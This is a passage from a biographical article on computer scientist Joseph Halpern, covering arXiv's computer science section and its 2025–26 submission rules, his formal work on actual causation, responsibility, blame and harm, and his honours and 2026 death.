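Computer science submissions took years to gain the momentum Halpern hoped for. They began to climb around 2007 and in 2012 overtook those in high-energy physics, the archive's original subject. Much of the later growth came from machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. Carr and colleagues seem to have been right that what worked for physicists would not transfer quickly to computing. But the section grew this much with little or none of the publishers' backing that they had thought so important.

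Halpern was still running CoRR in 2000 and, according to Computational Complexity, later moderated computer science papers for arXiv. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University has since chaired the section's editorial committee, which includes three members of Halpern's original committee: Steve Minton, Stuart Shieber and Jeffrey Ullman.

In 2025 the section received 136,823 papers, or about 375 a day, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*. That excludes another 15,395 listed mainly under other subjects. Moderators could no longer rely on authors to restrain themselves at that volume.

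On 31 October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice for computer science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. It now considers such papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. According to 404 Media, arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

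Whether or not the requirement is new, it reverses the order Halpern had in mind, in which authors posted papers first and journals certified them afterwards. Its effect on submissions is hard to judge because, although new computer science papers fell from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November, the monthly totals had changed by similar amounts earlier in the year.

In 2026 arXiv introduced further restrictions, this time for all subjects. In January it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient qualification for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an established author. CoRR's founders had thought the address was enough. In May arXiv announced year-long bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives citations to non-existent papers as an example of the evidence arXiv looks for.

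On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit organisation. Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, had been covering arXiv's deficits and could no longer afford to. Some potential donors, especially in Europe and Asia, had also been reluctant to send money for arXiv to an American university.

Three months later arXiv limited every submitter to two papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions across all subjects had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejected papers count towards the limit. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, papers that a co-author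 submits do not.

In 2000 Halpern asked what would stop authors from cluttering the archive with early drafts. His answer was "Nothing", though he trusted that embarrassment and the indifference of busy readers would be enough. Boboris points to another restraint, which Halpern had not needed to mention. Before AI, a person could produce papers only so fast in practice, and moderators had to deal only with the few who far exceeded that limit.

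The cap is compatible with the founding rule because it limits the number of papers without judging them. Moderation has changed much more. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich, who also chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that volunteer moderators are central to its process for "detecting and rejecting low-quality papers". arXiv now expects a paper to be of scholarly interest and to advance its field, whereas in 1998 moderators were not supposed to judge quality or novelty. Moderation is still far less than peer review, but it now involves more than checking that a paper is in the right place.

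Dietterich defended the cap as fair to other authors, whose papers could wait days or weeks while moderators dealt with a small group who submitted many poor ones. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objected that it makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time the moderators have. The cap is a real burden on a productive author with three good papers in a month, and that burden is harder to justify if the cap outlasts the emergency. The cap also did not reduce total submissions at first. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, its first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person does not prevent growth in the number of people who submit one or two papers each.

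## Work on causality, responsibility and harm, and the last years at Cornell

Soon after CoRR opened, Halpern began publishing on causality, a new subject for him. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had told him around 1990 that causality was the future. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) compare the remark to the scene in *The Graduate* in which Dustin Hoffman's character hears that the future is in plastics. They wrote the paper for a volume in Pearl's honour, and Philosophie.ch lists Halpern as a co-editor of that volume.

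Halpern and Pearl worked on actual causes, the events that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. "Thirty years of smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, while "Smoking causes lung cancer" describes a general tendency. Courts and accident investigators have to decide questions about actual causes. For Pearl, the subject was a side topic in a much larger theory. He published his first definition in his book *Causality* in 2000, and according to Hitchcock's *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021), his other two came out of his papers with Halpern.

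### Structural causal models

Their definitions rely on structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that show how the value of each variable depends on the others. The geneticist Sewall Wright used equations like these in the 1920s, but Pearl developed the modern framework.

Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Let L, M and F stand for the lightning, the match and the fire, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either the lightning or the match alone is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If it takes both, F = min(L, M). To work out what would have happened without the match, one discards the equation that normally determines M, sets M to 0 and solves the rest. The forest still burns under the first equation but not under the second.

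The equations work in one direction only. For example, air pressure determines the reading on a barometer, but moving the needle by hand does not change the pressure.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, though it may look so. The equations describe what would happen under every possible change, regardless of what actually happened, whereas an actual cause depends on it. For example, F = max(L, M) is true of the forest even if there was never a fire.

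### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test fails in a stock example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it a moment later. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, though it clearly did.

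Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats the but-for test while holding some of the facts as they actually were. Let M be the model, u the background circumstances and φ the outcome. X is the suspected cause, which may be one variable or several, and x is its actual value. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
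- There are variables W, with actual values w, and a different value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In words, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, φ would have been false.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. This removes irrelevant extras, such as Suzy's sneezing while she throws.

The model for the bottle needs five variables: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

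| Variable | What happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits the bottle and it still shatters, which is why the but-for test fails. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if he does not throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, no matter which actual facts are held fixed.

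The result depends on having the variables SH and BH in the model. With only the two throws and the bottle, the equations treat Suzy and Billy alike, and the two throws together are the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore accept that causal judgements are partly subjective, whereas most philosophers had assumed that they were analysing something objective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, but people can choose different variables. A traffic engineer may blame a car crash on the road design, a sociologist on the pub nearby and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up, and a suitable model can support each of them.

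### Revisions and objections

The 2001 version of the definition allowed imagined changes to the other facts, for example that Billy had not thrown. Pearl and Mark Hopkins soon found a case where this was too permissive. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. If B had fired and C had not, the death would have depended on A's loading B's gun, so under the definition A's loading was a cause of death even though nobody fired that gun.

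Halpern and Pearl added a restriction in 2005 that dealt with this case, but others found more problem cases. For instance, in an election won 17–2, the two people who voted for the loser counted as causes of the winner's victory under the definition if a third candidate stood, even one who received no votes. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern wrote that the definition had a "serious defect".

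His 2015 version forbids imagined changes to anything except the suspected cause. B did not fire, so one cannot suppose that he did. This definition is also simpler and makes checking whether something is a cause computationally easier. Halpern did not think he could prove any definition to be the "right" one, and said the best one could do was show that it was useful.

One problem remained in all three versions. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and lives. If one holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

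Halpern responded by adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are, which he had developed with Hitchcock. A hypothetical situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what happened. A situation where the coffee contains poison but no antidote contradicts the assassin's motive, so it should not count.

Reviewing Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016), Rosenberg and Glymour object that this remedy undermines the bottle example. Showing that Suzy's throw is a cause requires supposing that Billy, who has perfect aim, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Halpern had noticed the difficulty and replied in the book that such a miss "does not seem so abnormal". The reviewers thought he was assuming what he needed. They seem to be right, since Billy's aim is as much a part of the bottle example as the motive is of the assassin example.

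Rosenberg and Glymour also describe a gang leader who shoots a man, and an obedient henchman who shoots at the same moment because the leader does. Either bullet alone would have killed him. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader's shot is a cause of death, because the henchman would not have fired without it. If the henchman alone had held back, the man would still have died. Rosenberg and Glymour call this verdict "morally intolerable". Halpern told them that he accepted it for the abstract pattern of equations, though he did not expressly apply it to the murder.

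A method in his 2015 paper does make the henchman a cause. It requires extra variables that show whether the man died from one person's bullet alone or from both. The man did not die from the leader's bullet alone, and if one holds that fact fixed, he survives when the henchman does not shoot. But then the henchman's guilt depends on how much detail the model includes, and a court would need a reason to accept that.

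### Responsibility and blame

Halpern worked with Hana Chockler, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, to turn the yes-or-no question of causation into one of degree. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's act became decisive. Someone whose act is not a cause has a degree of 0.

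Suppose that a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote is decisive, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Each voter's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter's vote decisive. Here k is 5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5 instead, k is 0 for the six voters in the majority, so each has a responsibility of 1, while the five in the minority have none.

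They built this measure on the 2001 definition, under which every voter in the 11–0 election is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, the causes are groups of six voters, because six would have to change their votes to reverse the result, and each individual is only part of a cause.

The shares need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6, so one cannot use them directly to divide damages. They work better as a measure of how many backups there are. With Orna Kupferman, Chockler and Halpern applied the idea to checking computer systems, where a component has a responsibility of 1 for a result if its failure alone would prevent that result.

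Blame also takes account of what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the person's expected responsibility, averaged over the situations they think possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, and each thinks he is as likely as the others to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

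Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous to people with high blood pressure has no blame for a death it causes. A lawyer may argue that the doctor should have known, and the calculation will give a different answer if it uses the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. The formula does not determine which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern also left out intentions, and said that their definitions did not by themselves decide moral questions.

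Halpern later used blame to fill a gap in his account of causes. In one example, a company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and another dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. By the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause of the deaths. But the second bears some of the blame if it did not know how much the first would dump and thought its own 60 kilograms might be decisive.

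### Harm

Philosophers had found harm even harder to define than causation. Ben Bradley, for example, called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested abandoning the notion. A common account is that an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. In Bradley's counterexample, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so by this account the heart attack did not harm him. The case has the same structure as that of Suzy and Billy, and Halpern's definition of a cause solves it in the same way.

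The common account also makes it harmful not to give someone a present. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) avoid this by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and choosing a default utility to compare it with. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative act would have led to a better outcome. In working out what the alternative would have led to, one may again hold some facts at their actual values.

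For example, a diner considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the natural default is a tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so there is no harm, even though the diner does the same thing and the waiter loses the same amount.

Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They think reasonable people can disagree about it, and consider this an advantage because it shows what a dispute is about. If a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour that a human doctor would probably have found, the patient's family may compare the outcome with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital may reply that its software is more accurate overall, and that the right comparison is with other outcomes of using it.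 The definition identifies the disagreement, but a judge would have to settle it on other grounds.

The three linked the work to autonomous systems for two reasons. First, lawmakers were starting to rely on the word "harm". "Harm" or "harmful" appeared more than 25 times in the European Union's proposed AI Act, and British law commissions had recommended that manufacturers rather than drivers be held responsible for crashes by self-driving cars. Second, people have an informal understanding of harm to guide them, but machines do not and so need a formal definition.

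Their main example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him. Hitting the fence injures Bob, but less badly than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him, because he would have been unhurt if it had hit neither the fence nor the stationary car, and the analysis holds fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary car.

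It seems odd to say that the car harmed Bob when it saved him from something worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. The car did not strictly harm Bob if it could only hit the fence or do nothing. It did if it could also have alerted him and he is right that he would have steered around the obstacle in time.

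A talk by Jonathan Richens had prompted one of the three to look closely at harm, but they disagreed with his solution. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson compare what someone did with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this definition, a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues call their rivals' definition too permissive because it leaves so much freedom in choosing which facts to hold fixed, a point that Bob's car illustrates well. They add that the two approaches nearly agree about strict harm.

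In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern went on to ask how much harm an act does.

### Public remarks on AI

In 2016 Halpern and his Cornell colleague Bart Selman joined the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, as co-principal investigators. The centre works on making AI systems act in line with human values. In Cornell's announcement, *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* (Steele, 2016), Selman said that "the horrors we've seen in the movies" would not happen if people structured machines' decisions properly.

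Halpern spoke mainly about uncertainty. Philosophers usually stipulate who will die in the trolley problem, in which a person can save several others from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. Halpern pointed out that a real decision-maker would not know how many people the crash would kill. He thought large amounts of data would help machines estimate the probabilities of such outcomes. He ended by asking how we should prepare ourselves for the arrival of "massive AI and robots".

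### Honours and last years

Most of Halpern's other honours were for his work on knowledge and uncertainty. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected him a Fellow in 1993 for theoretical research on the logics of knowledge, common knowledge, belief and probability. ACM made him a Fellow in 2002, and in 2008 he received the Allen Newell Award, which is for careers that range widely within computer science or connect it with other fields.

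The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Halpern in 2015. It credits him with work on knowledge, with tools for reasoning about causality, awareness and imperfect recall, and with shaping the study of systems with many agents. Cornell named him the Joseph C. Ford Professor of Engineering in 2017. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2019 for his methods of reasoning about knowledge, belief and uncertainty and their use in distributed computing. Its citation did not mention causality, although he had been publishing on it for almost twenty years.

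He spent 2018–19 as a visiting scholar at the California Institute of Technology, Hitchcock's university, according to the University of Toronto's *Dr. Joseph Halpern*. In 2024 he went to Hanoi for KR, the main conference on knowledge representation, the study of how to express knowledge in a form computers can reason with. In *In Memoriam Joe Halpern*, Kern-Isberner (2026) recalls Halpern's public conversation there with Sheila McIlraith and Murray Shanahan about the field's great ideas and what they could offer its future.

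Halpern died in Ithaca on 13 February 2026, aged 72. Jon Kleinberg, a fellow computer scientist at Cornell, called him "a creator of beautiful abstractions" in a tribute that The Cornell Daily Sun reprinted.

Beckers and Chockler helped organise a one-day memorial workshop in Lisbon, set for 19 July 2026 during the Federated Logic Conference. The FLoC (2026) programme listed 16 invited speakers, including Moses, Vardi, Koller, Kupferman and van Benthem. Four of the eight accepted papers were about causality, including one on computing the actual causes of a neural network's predictions.

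*Games and Economic Behavior* is planning a special issue in Halpern's memory, on knowledge and rationality in game theory, decision theory, logic and AI. The guest editors are Lawrence Blume, Moses, Rafael Pass and Schipper (Schipper 2026, *Special Issue in Memory of Joseph Y. Halpern*). They will accept submissions until 13 February 2027, the first anniversary of his death.
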